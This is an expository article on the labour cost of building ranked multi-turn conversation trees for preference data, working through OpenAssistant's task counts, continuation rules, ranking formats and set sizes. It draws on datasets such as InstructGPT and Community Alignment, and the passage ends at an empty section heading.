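# Annotation cost and the scarcity of later-turn comparisons in tree-structured dialogue collection

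## What a ranked conversation tree is and how one is grown

Preference data consists of human judgements about which of two or more replies from an AI assistant is better. Developers use it to train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, in the many cases where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Judging two answers is much easier than writing a good one, and Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a central reason the method works so well.

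Developers use the judgements to train the assistant in one of two ways. In the older method, they first train a reward model, a separate model that reads a conversation and gives the assistant's last reply a score, r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the human choices, on the assumption that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write replies that score highly. The other method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. Developers can use the same collection for both methods. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its reward models on all the comparisons it had at the time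 and used only the latest batches for DPO. Both methods use pairs of replies, and Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook that almost everyone trains on pairs of one chosen and one rejected reply.

Many conversations with an assistant continue well past the first answer, but data on these later turns is scarce. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *MUSIC*, a paper on reward models for longer conversations, that widely used datasets consist mostly of pairs of answers to a single question, or of longer conversations that differ only in the last reply. A ranked conversation tree is one way to collect judgements from the middle of a conversation as well.

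### One tree, message by message

Suppose a user asks why the back tyre of their bicycle goes flat every two days. The assistant gives two replies. Reply A lists the usual causes and suggests feeling inside the tyre for glass. Reply B recommends buying a new tyre. An annotator, a person who writes or judges messages for the dataset, prefers A.

The conversation can continue from A. The user has found a sliver of glass and asks whether the inner tube needs replacing. Reply A1 explains how to patch it, while A2 says that a punctured tube must be thrown away, and the annotator prefers A1. The user might then respond to A1 by asking how long the glue has to dry. The conversation could also continue from B, but the user's next message would be different, perhaps a question about which tyre to buy, with its own replies, B1 and B2.

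All the conversations that share this opening message make up one conversation tree, which branches wherever a message has more than one reply. A turn is one user message and all the assistant replies to it, so the opening question with A and B is turn 1, and the question about the inner tube with A1 and A2 belongs to turn 2. Replies to the same user message with the same history are sibling replies, and they form a sibling set, which the annotator judges as a group. A comparison is one judgement that a reply is better than another given the same history. Preferring A to B is a comparison, but preferring A1 to B1 is not, because they answer different questions.

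A message's depth is the number of steps from the opening message, which has depth 0. A and B sit at depth 1, the next user message at depth 2, and A1 and A2 at depth 3. Turn t has its user message at depth 2t − 2 and its replies at depth 2t − 1. With this numbering, a tree capped at depth 5 has room for three full turns. If the opening message had depth 1 instead, the same cap would leave room for only two full turns and an unanswered user message.

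A sibling set of b replies gives up to b(b − 1)/2 comparisons, which is one for two replies, three for three and six for four. Ties can lower this number, and so can the task the annotator is given. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, present Community Alignment, a Meta dataset whose annotators picked their favourite of four replies at each of two to four turns. Each choice gives three comparisons, between the favourite and each of the other replies, but doesn't rank those other replies against one another. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that when every reply has a score, as in the PRISM dataset, a developer can train on the remaining pairs too.

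Some comparisons are discarded before training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Anthropic paper behind a widely used public dataset, Bai, Jones and colleagues asked crowdworkers how strong each preference was and kept only comparisons above the weakest level. A comparison is usable if it passes filtering, is not a tie, and has enough agreement between annotators to train or test on.

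### Which replies get a follow-up

After each ranking, a continuation rule determines which replies receive another user message. The table applies three of these rules to the bicycle tree, with two replies wherever an annotator makes a choice and a stop after turn 3.

| Continuation rule | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue every sibling | 3 messages, 1 comparison | 6 messages, 2 comparisons | 12 messages, 4 comparisons | 21 messages, 7 comparisons |
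| Continue only the preferred reply | 3 messages, 1 comparison | 3 messages, 1 comparison | 3 messages, 1 comparison | 9 messages, 3 comparisons |
| Rank nothing until the final turn | 2 messages, 0 comparisons | 2 messages, 0 comparisons | 3 messages, 1 comparison | 7 messages, 1 comparison |

If every sibling continues, B gets a follow-up too, and so do A1, A2, B1 and B2. The number of sibling sets doubles at each turn (with b replies it multiplies by b), and more than half of the comparisons fall at turn 3. However, all four turn-3 comparisons descend from the same complaint about a flat tyre. Three of them also have a rejected reply in their history, since only the path through A and A1 avoids one. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose of the data, because assistants do give bad answers and users do reply to them.

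Continuing only the preferred reply produces a single line of conversation with one rejected reply at each turn. Turn 3 then has one comparison instead of four. There is still one comparison for every three messages, so a planner limited to 21 messages could run two of these conversations on unrelated subjects and have enough left for the first turn of a third. According to Lambert, this is the traditional rule when annotators rank every turn. Bai and colleagues used it, showing crowdworkers two replies at each turn and having them pick one to continue from. A conversation typically contained about four comparisons.

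The choice of reply also affects the direction of the conversation. In the helpfulness half of that Anthropic project, conversations continued from the better reply and moved toward good behaviour. In the other half, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful output, and conversations continued from the more harmful reply and got worse. Bai and colleagues believed this difference made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised anyone training a harmless assistant to continue mainly from the better reply.

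Continuing the worse reply instead can also make sense. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) describes UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems with checkable answers. A correct answer ends its branch, while the incorrect one continues to the next turn along with criticism of it, for at most five turns. Every later comparison is therefore about repairing a mistake. A dataset that continues only preferred replies has few such comparisons, so it gives a reward model few examples of good recovery.

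Under the last rule in the table, the conversation runs with one reply per turn and the annotator gets a choice only at the end. This takes seven messages to produce only one comparison, but most of that work is unnecessary if the conversation already exists, for instance in a log of past chats. In final-turn pair collection, annotators see an existing conversation and compare replies to its last user message. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a recent dataset with preferences only at that turn. The planner can still get comparisons at later turns by choosing longer conversations, but each conversation yields only one comparison.

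### Who writes and who judges

A single annotator can hold the whole conversation, writing the opening message, ranking the replies, writing the next message, and so on to the end. Bai and colleagues used this approach. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they spot-checked the writing and did not filter anyone on the quality of their judgements. They later found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Community Alignment's annotators also wrote every user message after the first, though some of their opening messages were pre-written.

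The alternative is to make each message a separate task for a different person. One person writes the opening message, others supply or judge the replies, and someone new writes the follow-up. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, divided a volunteer project this way to limit the loss when a volunteer quit. The drawback is that each new contributor must first read the conversation so far, which gets longer with every turn.

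Models can fill some of the roles. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the paper on DeepMind's Sparrow assistant, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had a model write the user's messages as well as the assistant's. Raters picked the best candidate for each message, and the conversation continued from their pick. *InterMT* (2025) describes a process in which models first grow the whole tree of questions and answers. Human annotators then judge both single turns and whole conversations, and select the branches to keep.

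According to Lambert's short passage on multi-turn data, a preference normally applies only to replies to the final prompt. When annotators rank every turn, the conversation has to continue during the session. The chosen reply goes into the history, and the model can produce the next set of replies only after the annotator writes the next message. This requires live endpoints, which are running copies of the model that answer requests immediately, and somebody has to maintain them for as long as the collection lasts. For Llama 3, Meta deployed several models for annotation after each round of training and drew the two replies to each prompt from different ones. Final-turn pairs don't require live endpoints, because a team can generate all the replies in advance.

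Slow endpoints also increase wage costs. One type of model in the Anthropic project usually generated 16 candidate replies and screened them before the crowdworker saw any. Crowdworkers reported that conversations with it took longer, and Bai and colleagues raised the workers' pay.

Lambert goes further and considers multi-turn collection not really practical unless the person who writes the prompts can also label the replies. That is probably right for someone waiting at a chat window, but it is less convincing for a queue of separate tasks, where a conversation can sit overnight between messages. The OpenAssistant volunteers also wrote most of the replies themselves, so they needed no live model. One argument for giving the two jobs to different people is that a person who asks a question may favour the answer that flatters their own views, a bias known as sycophancy. Lambert treats whether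 to split the jobs as an open question and credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring it.

### What a planner needs to know

The cost of one comparison depends on wages and, less visibly, on how much people have to write, read and wait for before an annotator can make a judgement. Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Going by the table, the continuation rule alone can raise the number of messages per comparison from three to seven.

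The planner also has to consider the turn at which each comparison falls. The table assumes that every conversation reaches turn 3, but in a real collection some annotators stop early and moderators remove messages, so the number of separate conversations still running falls from turn to turn. Because of this depth attrition, a large total can include very few comparisons at the later turns.

The hardest question to answer is how much a new comparison adds to those already held. The four turn-3 comparisons in the fully grown bicycle tree share an opening message and some of their history, so they probably teach a reward model less than four from unrelated conversations would. New comparisons also become less informative as the assistant improves. Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 batches for an earlier model, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of pairs that annotators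 found nearly equal rose dramatically as improved versions supplied the replies.

Li and colleagues have some evidence that differences spread over several turns teach reward models something that final-turn pairs do not. They added about 31,000 synthetic pairs, in which one conversation was worse than the other across several turns, to about 73,000 standard pairs. They then used reward models trained with and without the extra pairs to choose the assistant's replies in three-turn conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the conversations better when the reward model had been trained with the extra pairs, but it had also written those pairs. The extra pairs also contrast whole conversations with different user messages, so the result is only weak evidence about the value of one more ranked sibling set at turn 3.

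## Counting the labour in one tree

To price a tree, a planner first lists the work it requires: writing each message, doing every check on it and ranking each sibling set. OpenAssistant is a useful example because it published both its settings and its totals. Volunteers built its trees on a public website between January and November 2023, one small task at a time.

### The tasks and the stages

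Kilcher and colleagues describe five kinds of task for volunteers: writing an opening message, replying as the assistant, writing a follow-up as the user, labelling a message, and ranking the replies to a message. These take very different amounts of effort. Replying as the assistant often meant looking things up elsewhere, and the site awarded extra points for it, while follow-ups had no strict quality requirements. Writing opening messages was so popular that the project ran a lottery to decide which ones would grow into trees.

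Labelling, or review, was the project's quality check. A reviewer read a message and the conversation before it, then marked whether the message was spam, whether it broke the guidelines and how good it was. Only about one in ten reviews of user follow-ups required the full set of labels. Volunteers ranked replies by dragging them into order. LAION, the nonprofit that hosted the project, told volunteers on its instruction page *Ranking assistant replies* to compare every reply and not just pick out the best and the worst.

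A new tree started with reviews of its opening message. Kilcher and colleagues gave this check special attention because all the later work, potentially several dozen tasks, depended on that one message. A message that passed entered the lottery. If it was drawn, the tree grew to its target size, volunteers ranked the replies, and the software merged their rankings and marked the tree as ready for export. Trees could also drop out because of poor messages or a moderator's decision. LAION's technical documentation page *Get Message Tree State* lists ten possible states for a tree.

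The published settings allowed at most two replies to any message and one user follow-up to each assistant reply. Each tree had a target size of nine messages and a maximum depth of five. Each message needed three reviews, and each sibling set needed three rankings.

These were the settings when Kilcher and colleagues wrote their paper, but they had varied during the collection. The software stored a target size, a maximum depth and a maximum number of replies for each tree separately, so two trees in the same dataset may have grown under different limits. OpenAssistant's *Data Collection MVP*, a set of planning slides from just before the launch, shows a tree with four user follow-ups beneath two assistant replies, where the later settings would have allowed two.

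### Forty-five tasks for three comparisons

Suppose the bicycle tree from the previous section fills up level by level under the published settings. The opening question gets replies A and B, each of those gets a follow-up, and each follow-up gets two replies. That makes 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 messages, so the tree stops there.

| Depth | Messages | Writing tasks | Reviews | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
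| 0 | 1 opening message | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 assistant replies | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 user follow-ups | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 assistant replies | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Whole tree | 9 messages | 9 | 27 | 9 |

The tree takes 45 tasks in total. It has three sibling sets, one at turn 1 and two at turn 2, and each contains two replies, so the tree yields three comparisons. Three people rank each pair, giving nine rankings, but the three rankings of a pair are merged into one comparison. Each comparison therefore takes an average of 15 tasks, 9 of which are reviews.

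This tree has no comparisons at turn 3, even though a maximum depth of 5 leaves room for them. Filling turn 3 would take another four follow-ups and eight replies, bringing the total to 21 messages and 105 tasks. A tree that fills level by level reaches its message limit long before its depth limit, so a dataset with a documented maximum depth of 5 may not contain three full turns.

Real trees were less regular because the software chose which message to extend partly at random, preferring messages with fewer than two replies. Suppose it had started a new follow-up at depth 4 while one of the turn-2 sibling sets still had only one reply. The tree would again have nine messages, but that reply would have nothing to be ranked against, and the new follow-up would have no reply. Volunteers would have done 42 tasks for two comparisons, or 21 per comparison. A planner can avoid this by having the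 software complete each sibling set before it starts another.

The count of 45 also applies only to a tree in which every message passes review. A rejected message wastes one writing task and up to three reviews, and then somebody has to write a replacement. The count excludes the time moderators spent checking flagged messages by hand.

### The same nine messages in a single line

If the project continues only one reply at each turn, first A and then A1, three full turns take nine messages, 27 reviews and nine rankings. That is again 45 tasks for three comparisons, one from each sibling set, but now each comparison falls at a different turn.

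| Nine messages, 45 tasks | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply continued | 1 comparison | 2 comparisons | 0 comparisons |
| One reply continued | 1 comparison | 1 comparison | 1 comparison |

A project with OpenAssistant's settings could have collected turn-3 comparisons without adding any tasks, by giving up one of the two comparisons at turn 2. Those two came from different branches, one of which followed the reply that volunteers had ranked lower.

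The tasks do get somewhat longer. If everyone reads the whole conversation up to the point where they are working, a writer reads everything above the new message, a reviewer reads the same plus the message itself, and a ranker reads the conversation and both replies. Over all 45 tasks, volunteers read 138 messages for the wide tree and 168 for the single line, or 22% more. The extra reading is modest at three turns, but it grows as conversations get longer.

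Timing is also a problem. In OpenAssistant's software, ranking was a separate state that a tree apparently entered only after it had finished growing, so nobody would know which reply was preferred when the follow-up was due. A project that wants to continue the preferred reply has to collect its three rankings at turn 1 before anyone can write the message that opens turn 2, and then wait again before turn 3. Continuing a randomly chosen reply removes the wait but sends about half of the conversations through the worse of two replies.

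### Formulas for other trees

The same count works for any number of replies. A sibling set with b replies needs b + 1 messages, because the user message comes with it. If each message gets v reviews and each set gets k rankings, then

tasks per sibling set = (b + 1)(1 + v) + k.

With OpenAssistant's numbers, that is 3 × 4 + 3 = 15.

The number of sibling sets depends on how many replies in each set are continued. If c of the b replies each receive one follow-up, turn t has c^(t−1) sets. If every reply is continued (c = b), a tree with T full turns has (b^T − 1)/(b − 1) sets. If only one reply is continued (c = 1), the tree has T sets. The number of messages is the number of sets times b + 1, and the labour is the number of sets times the tasks per set.

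| Replies per set | Messages per set | Tasks per set | Messages for three full turns, every reply continued | Messages for three full turns, one reply continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 21 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 19 | 52 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | 23 | 105 | 15 |

Going from two replies to four multiplies the size of the fully continued tree by five, but it adds only six messages to the single line. The large tree is also very lopsided, with 16 of its 21 sibling sets at turn 3. (A ranking of four replies also implies more comparisons than a ranking of two, so tasks per set is not yet a price per comparison.)

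If one reply in each set of b continues, a limit of N messages allows N/(b + 1) full turns, rounded down. Nine messages allow three turns with two replies per set, two turns with three, and one turn with four. If every reply continues, completing turn 2 takes (b + 1)² messages, which is 9, 16 or 25 for two, three or four replies per set. OpenAssistant's target of nine messages is exactly enough for two such turns with two replies per set.

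Most of the 15 tasks per set come from OpenAssistant's design, and a different design can drop many of them. Having a model write the assistant's replies removes two of the three writing tasks, and not reviewing those replies for spam removes six of the nine reviews. That leaves seven tasks: writing the user message, reviewing it three times and ranking the replies three times. In Bai and colleagues' project, the crowdworkers who wrote the messages also chose between two replies, so each comparison needed only two tasks apart from spot checks.

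OpenAssistant's heavier process made sense for a website open to anyone, where some contributors would post spam or paste in answers from ChatGPT. A company with paid and screened annotators has less reason to copy it. Human-written replies may also have been worse training material. Reinforcement learning improved OpenAssistant's models less consistently than Kilcher and colleagues had expected from earlier work. They suspected this was partly because they had trained their reward models on rankings of human-written replies instead of replies from their own model.

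### Checking the count against the project's totals

Kilcher and colleagues report that volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. The first release had 10,968 complete trees containing 92,365 messages. That is an average of 8.4 messages per tree, close to the target of nine. At five tasks per message (45 divided by 9), an average complete tree should have taken about 42 tasks. Dividing all the tasks by the number of complete trees gives about 57 tasks per tree.

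The figure of 57 is an upper bound, because the 625,000 tasks include work on trees that were never completed. Most of these trees were the 52,159 opening messages still waiting in the lottery. If each message took one writing task and three reviews, they account for about 209,000 tasks, a third of the total. Some of the remaining tasks went into trees that were still growing or had been abandoned.

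The published settings imply more work than the volunteers did. At five tasks per message, the complete trees would have needed about 462,000 tasks. Adding the waiting opening messages brings the total to roughly 670,000, not counting other unfinished trees. Software generated 8,576 of the released messages, which explains only a little of the difference. Most likely, some messages got fewer than three reviews or some sibling sets got fewer than three rankings, which fits with the settings having varied.

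The average size of a tree also depends on the release. OpenAssistant's download page for the first release lists 10,364 finished trees with 88,838 messages, excluding spam and deleted messages. With that number of trees, the upper bound rises to about 60 tasks. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* documents the project's last release, which has 13,854 finished trees with 135,174 messages. That is 9.8 messages per tree, more than the published target, so some trees must have grown past nine.

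For a paid collection, 45 tasks per tree is a better starting estimate than 57. OpenAssistant had almost five unused opening messages for every complete tree, and this surplus was acceptable because unpaid volunteers enjoyed writing them. A paying project would order only the opening messages it meant to use, plus an allowance for rejected messages. It would also have to time each kind of task, because 45 tasks could take a few hours or a few days of work, depending mostly on how long people take to write a good assistant reply.

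### Merging the rankings, and what repetition buys

Three people ranking the same replies often disagree, so OpenAssistant combined their rankings into one using a variant of Tideman's method, a voting system also called ranked pairs. For every pair of replies, the software counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts the results one at a time, starting with the most decisive, and skips any result that contradicts those already accepted.

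Kilcher and colleagues give an example with three replies. Two people rank them A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C. Everyone prefers A to C and B to C, so the software accepts those results first. It then accepts A over B, which won two votes to one, and the merged order is A, B, C. Skipping matters only when the results form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. With three rankers and three replies, each result in such a circle is two votes to one, so there is no weakest result to skip and the order depends on how the software breaks ties. When a sibling set has only two replies, as under the published settings, the method is equivalent to a majority vote.

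Much of the value of having several people rank the same pair of replies is that it shows which comparisons to trust. Suppose that each of three rankers has a 70% chance of picking the reply that most people would prefer, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority then picks that reply 78% of the time. All three rankers agree on 37% of pairs, and they are right on about 93% of those. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single ranker.

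In OpenAssistant's design, the extra rankings added few tasks. The nine-message tree took 45 tasks and would have taken 39 with one ranking per sibling set. At that rate, 45 tasks would have produced about three and a half comparisons at 70% accuracy instead of three at 78%, which seems a poor trade. Extra judgements are harder to justify when replies take almost no labour to produce. In a design like that of Bai and colleagues, asking two more people to judge each pair would double the tasks per comparison from two to four, and a planner might reasonably prefer twice as many comparisons with one judgement each.

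Repeated judging is common in newer datasets too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* had three to five people judge each pair and kept the three judgements that agreed most. It also dropped any pair if even one annotator said neither reply was valid. This filtering removes careless answers, but it also makes agreement among the three remaining judgements higher than it was among all the annotators.

More rankings from the same kind of people can't correct a preference that those people share. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of replies. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, even though these pairs were the easier ones. OpenAssistant may have been especially exposed to this problem, since in a survey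 of its annotators that 270 people answered, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26. Such disagreements may cancel out if the goal is only to rank a handful of models, and in MultiPref both groups put the six models in the same order. They are more likely to affect a reward model, because it learns from the individual comparisons.

OpenAssistant's published files contain the merged rank of each reply but not the volunteers' separate rankings behind it, so users can't tell a unanimous comparison from a two-to-one split. According to *Whose Gold?*, datasets that keep each annotator's judgement are scarce. Keeping these judgements takes no extra labour, so a project that collects three rankings per sibling set should store all three.

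## Choosing how many replies to rank at each turn

A planner can get more comparisons from a conversation without adding a turn by asking annotators to rank more replies to the same user message. Ranking four replies instead of two raises the number of implied pairwise comparisons from one to six and requires only two more messages. However, the six comparisons overlap, since each reply appears in three of them, and annotators need time to read and sort the extra replies. If the conversation continues from every reply, the extra replies also multiply the number of branches at later turns.

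### What one more reply adds

Suppose the assistant gives four replies to the question about the flat tyre, and an annotator ranks them A, B, C, D. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, the other three comparisons follow. In general, b − 1 judgements between neighbours fix the order of b replies, and the rest of the b(b − 1)/2 comparisons follow from them. The table shows both counts, and its message counts include the user message.

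| Replies | Messages | Implied comparisons | Adjacent judgements | Implied comparisons per message | Adjacent judgements per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 10 | 36 | 8 | 3.60 | 0.80 |

Adding a reply to a set of b replies adds b implied comparisons but only one adjacent judgement. The number of adjacent judgements per message, the stricter measure of yield, nearly doubles from two replies to four but rises by only a third from four to nine.

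The number of replies ranked also changes the labour needed per comparison. With OpenAssistant's settings, a set of two replies takes 15 tasks and a set of four takes 23. Moving from two replies to four therefore reduces the labour from 15 tasks to just under four per implied comparison, but only to just under eight per adjacent judgement.

These task counts don't reflect the extra time a longer ranking takes. An annotator has to read the conversation so far and then every reply. At turn 1, going from two replies to four raises the reading from three messages to five, or 67%. At turn 3, the conversation already has five messages, so the same change raises the reading from seven messages to nine, or 29%. Larger sets therefore add proportionally less reading at later turns.

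As the number of replies grows, the work of sorting them grows somewhat faster than the work of reading them. The b − 1 adjacent judgements are enough only if the annotator already knows which replies are next to each other in the ranking, and at the start they don't. Even with the most efficient method, ordering three replies can take three comparisons, four can take five, and nine can take 19. Few people sort that methodically, so annotators probably make more.

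Neighbouring replies in the ranking also get harder to tell apart as the set grows. If the quality of replies follows a bell curve, the two replies in a pair differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while neighbours differ by 0.69 in a set of four and only 0.37 in a set of nine. If one standard deviation equals one point of reward-model score, people would prefer the better reply about 76% of the time at a gap of 1.13, but only 59% at 0.37. The best and worst replies move further apart, to an average of 2.06 standard deviations in a set of four, so a larger set gives a clearer pair to a developer who trains on only one pair per prompt.

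### Ranking, choosing a favourite or rating

Annotators don't have to rank the whole set. They can choose a favourite, or rate each reply on a scale.

| Format, with four replies | Annotator's work after reading | Comparisons | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Up to 5 comparisons if done efficiently | 6, minus ties | How large the differences are |
| Choosing the favourite | 3 comparisons | 3 | The order of the other three |
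| Rating each reply | 4 ratings | 6, minus ties | Which of two equally rated replies is better |

Picking only the best of four replies saves less work than it seems to, because the annotator still has to read all four. It takes about two fewer comparisons than a full ranking, but it also gives the dataset three fewer preference pairs. The saving is larger with nine replies, where finding the best takes eight comparisons and a full ranking can take 19.

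Theoretical work suggests that a larger set adds little if annotators only name a winner. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) considers a learner that orders a fixed pool of items by repeatedly showing subsets of them to a noisy judge. When the judge names only the winner, the minimum number of rounds doesn't fall as the subsets grow, so showing nine items at a time is essentially no better than showing two. If the judge ranks the top m items, the learner needs about m times fewer rounds. Ranking the top b − 1 of b replies also settles last place, so a full ranking needs about b − 1 times fewer rounds, which matches the number of adjacent judgements it contains. This supports the stricter count in the first table.

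*Exploiting Correlation to Achieve Faster Learning Rates in Low-Rank Preference Bandits* (2022) argues, however, that larger sets can help even when only the winner is recorded, if the items' rewards are correlated, because a preference for one item then gives information about similar ones. Replies to the same question may well have enough in common for this. But both papers study a fixed pool of items, whereas a reward model sees new replies to every prompt, so they are only a rough guide.

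A small experiment also supports this. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared full rankings with plain preferences in a driving task and a lunar-landing game, using 25 queries with three or five options each. The algorithm learned significantly faster from rankings in both cases, and rankings of three options worked as well as plain preferences among five.

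Choosing a favourite has another weakness when some replies are near-copies. Suppose three of the four replies are versions of the same answer, the fourth gives a different answer, and half the annotators prefer each answer. The fourth reply gets half the choices, while the three versions share the other half and get a sixth each. The fourth reply then wins three of every four comparisons with each version, even though annotators like the two answers equally. Full rankings avoid this because half of the annotators would place all three versions above the fourth reply.

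Ratings require no sorting, since annotators can score each reply as soon as they read it. They can also show that every reply in the set is bad, which neither of the other formats can do. But ratings are noisy, because an annotator's standard can drift between the first reply and the last. They also produce ties. On a seven-point scale, two random scores match one time in seven, and real scores probably cluster and match more often.

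### How OpenAI trained on ranked lists

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected ratings and rankings for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, a range chosen to collect comparisons faster. Before ranking, a contractor rated each reply from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, so this part of the work grew in proportion to the number of replies. The interface encouraged ties between replies of similar quality, and OpenAI dropped the tied pairs before training.

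The reward model's training set covered 33,207 prompts. That implies between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before accounting for ties, depending on how many prompts had four replies and how many had nine. The number of adjacent judgements is much lower, between about 100,000 and 270,000.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together as separate examples, a single pass through the data made the reward model overfit: it fit the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They explain that comparisons from the same ranking are highly correlated. One reply in a list of nine appears in up to eight comparisons, so a single pass could train the model on that reply eight times. Their reward models also overfitted quickly when trained on the whole dataset more than once.

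The solution was to keep all the comparisons from one prompt together in a single training step. The model scores each reply once, and the training loss is the average over all the pairs:

loss for one prompt = −[2 / (b(b − 1))] × the sum of log P(preferred reply beats the other).

Here P is the probability that the reward model gives to each human choice, calculated from the difference in scores. With this change the model no longer overfitted in a single pass and predicted held-out comparisons much better. Training also used much less computing power, since the model processed each reply once rather than once for every pair.

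Averaging the loss over each prompt's comparisons keeps prompts with more replies from dominating training simply because they generate more pairs, as Lambert explains. Each comparison from a list of nine replies counts for 1/36 and each from a list of four counts for 1/6, so both prompts have the same total weight. If developers train this way, a planner shouldn't expect 36 comparisons from one prompt to have 36 times the influence of a single comparison from a prompt with two replies.

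A developer can also train on the ranking as a whole using the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the replies, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, a reply's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^r, where r is its score. For two replies, this gives the same formula as the one used for ordinary comparisons.

If three replies, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with a probability of 67%, and B then beats C with a probability of 73%, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 49%. Treating the three comparisons as independent gives this order a similar probability, 47%, but also gives a 13% probability to circular results, which no ranking can contain. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on teaching robots from preferences, describes how splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but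 discards its joint structure.

Splitting also has the advantage of relying less on the Plackett–Luce model being right. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) shows that learning from the split pairs works for a much wider class of models of how people choose. These models still require the random part of each reply's appeal to be independent of the others', which is doubtful for nearly identical replies.

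*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives a more cautious estimate of what one ranking replaces. It proves that, under the Plackett–Luce model, ranking K items can replace up to K/2 independent comparisons, or up to two for a set of four. The paper says even that might be an artifact of the model. The proof requires a person to rank several copies of the same two items as if each copy were new, which real people are unlikely to do.

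### Four replies at a time in Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues collected the four-way choices in Community Alignment in two waves in 2025, from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They count 233,319 comparisons in the dataset, and the median annotator contributed 67 of them across 26 conversations.

The researchers almost certainly use "comparison" to mean one four-way choice. The dataset's codebook lists 90,256 conversations, which gives about 2.6 comparisons per conversation and fits the dataset's range of two to four turns. If the researchers had counted pairs, at three per choice, the average conversation would contain less than one choice. The choices yield about 700,000 pairs in total.

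Counting pairs instead of choices can also change a result. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people prefer replies that agree with the user. It expanded the 3,144 four-way choices in its English subset of Community Alignment into 9,432 pairs, and the 10,964 choices in its full Community Alignment sample into 32,891 pairs. It compared the full sample with samples from Bai and colleagues' dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. Community Alignment was the smallest of the three samples when counted in choices but the largest when counted in pairs, with more than half of all pairs.

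For each sample, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Bai and colleagues' data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Pooling all the pairs gives 5.5 points, but giving every human choice the same weight would raise this to 7.6.

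Community Alignment required all the user messages in a conversation to be related. Its codebook records the favourite reply at each turn, but not which reply the conversation continued from or how long a task took. Annotators were told that replies could take a few minutes to appear and that they should wait for all of them. If they were paid for that time at their rates of $28 to $90 an hour, a two-minute wait cost $0.93 to $3.00 per turn. Asking for fewer replies would probably have shortened the wait, because one model wrote several replies in a single output. Training added to the cost, since every annotator first had to complete ten multi-turn practice tasks.

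The replies were generated together because replies that a model produces separately are often nearly the same. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of its replies began with "Of course!" They also tested how often a set of four contained at least one reply that reflected traditional values. The average across models was 15% with separately generated replies, and asking a model to write four replies with diverse values raised it to 60%.

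In experiments where an AI judge chose the favourites according to particular values, models also learned those values far better from sets written by a single model asked for diversity than from ordinary replies by 21 models. The same judge scored the results, and the experiments didn't test general helpfulness. Still, a planner who is paying for a fourth reply should check that it differs from the first three.

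### Long lists and tired annotators

Annotators may become less careful as the list gets longer, which could cancel out the benefit of the extra replies. The InstructGPT results don't show whether this happens. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but this is a single figure for lists of all lengths. In a voluntary survey, six of 19 contractors found the work repetitive and seven did not, but these answers don't show whether ranking nine replies tired them more than ranking four.

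A fall in accuracy from 73% to 65% would remove most of the benefit of the larger set. The number of independent judgements needed to establish which of two replies people prefer is roughly proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the chance that one judgement is right. At 65%, a project needs more than twice as many judgements as at 73%, so three adjacent judgements from a set of four would provide about as much information as 1.3 judgements from separate pairs.

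The planner can measure the loss directly in a pilot by putting the same two replies into sets of two, four and six, giving the sets to different annotators, and shuffling the order each time. The planner then records how often annotators agree on those two replies at each set size and how long the whole task takes. If agreement falls as the sets grow, the planner can use the formula to check whether the extra replies are still worth having.

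### A third reply or a new prompt

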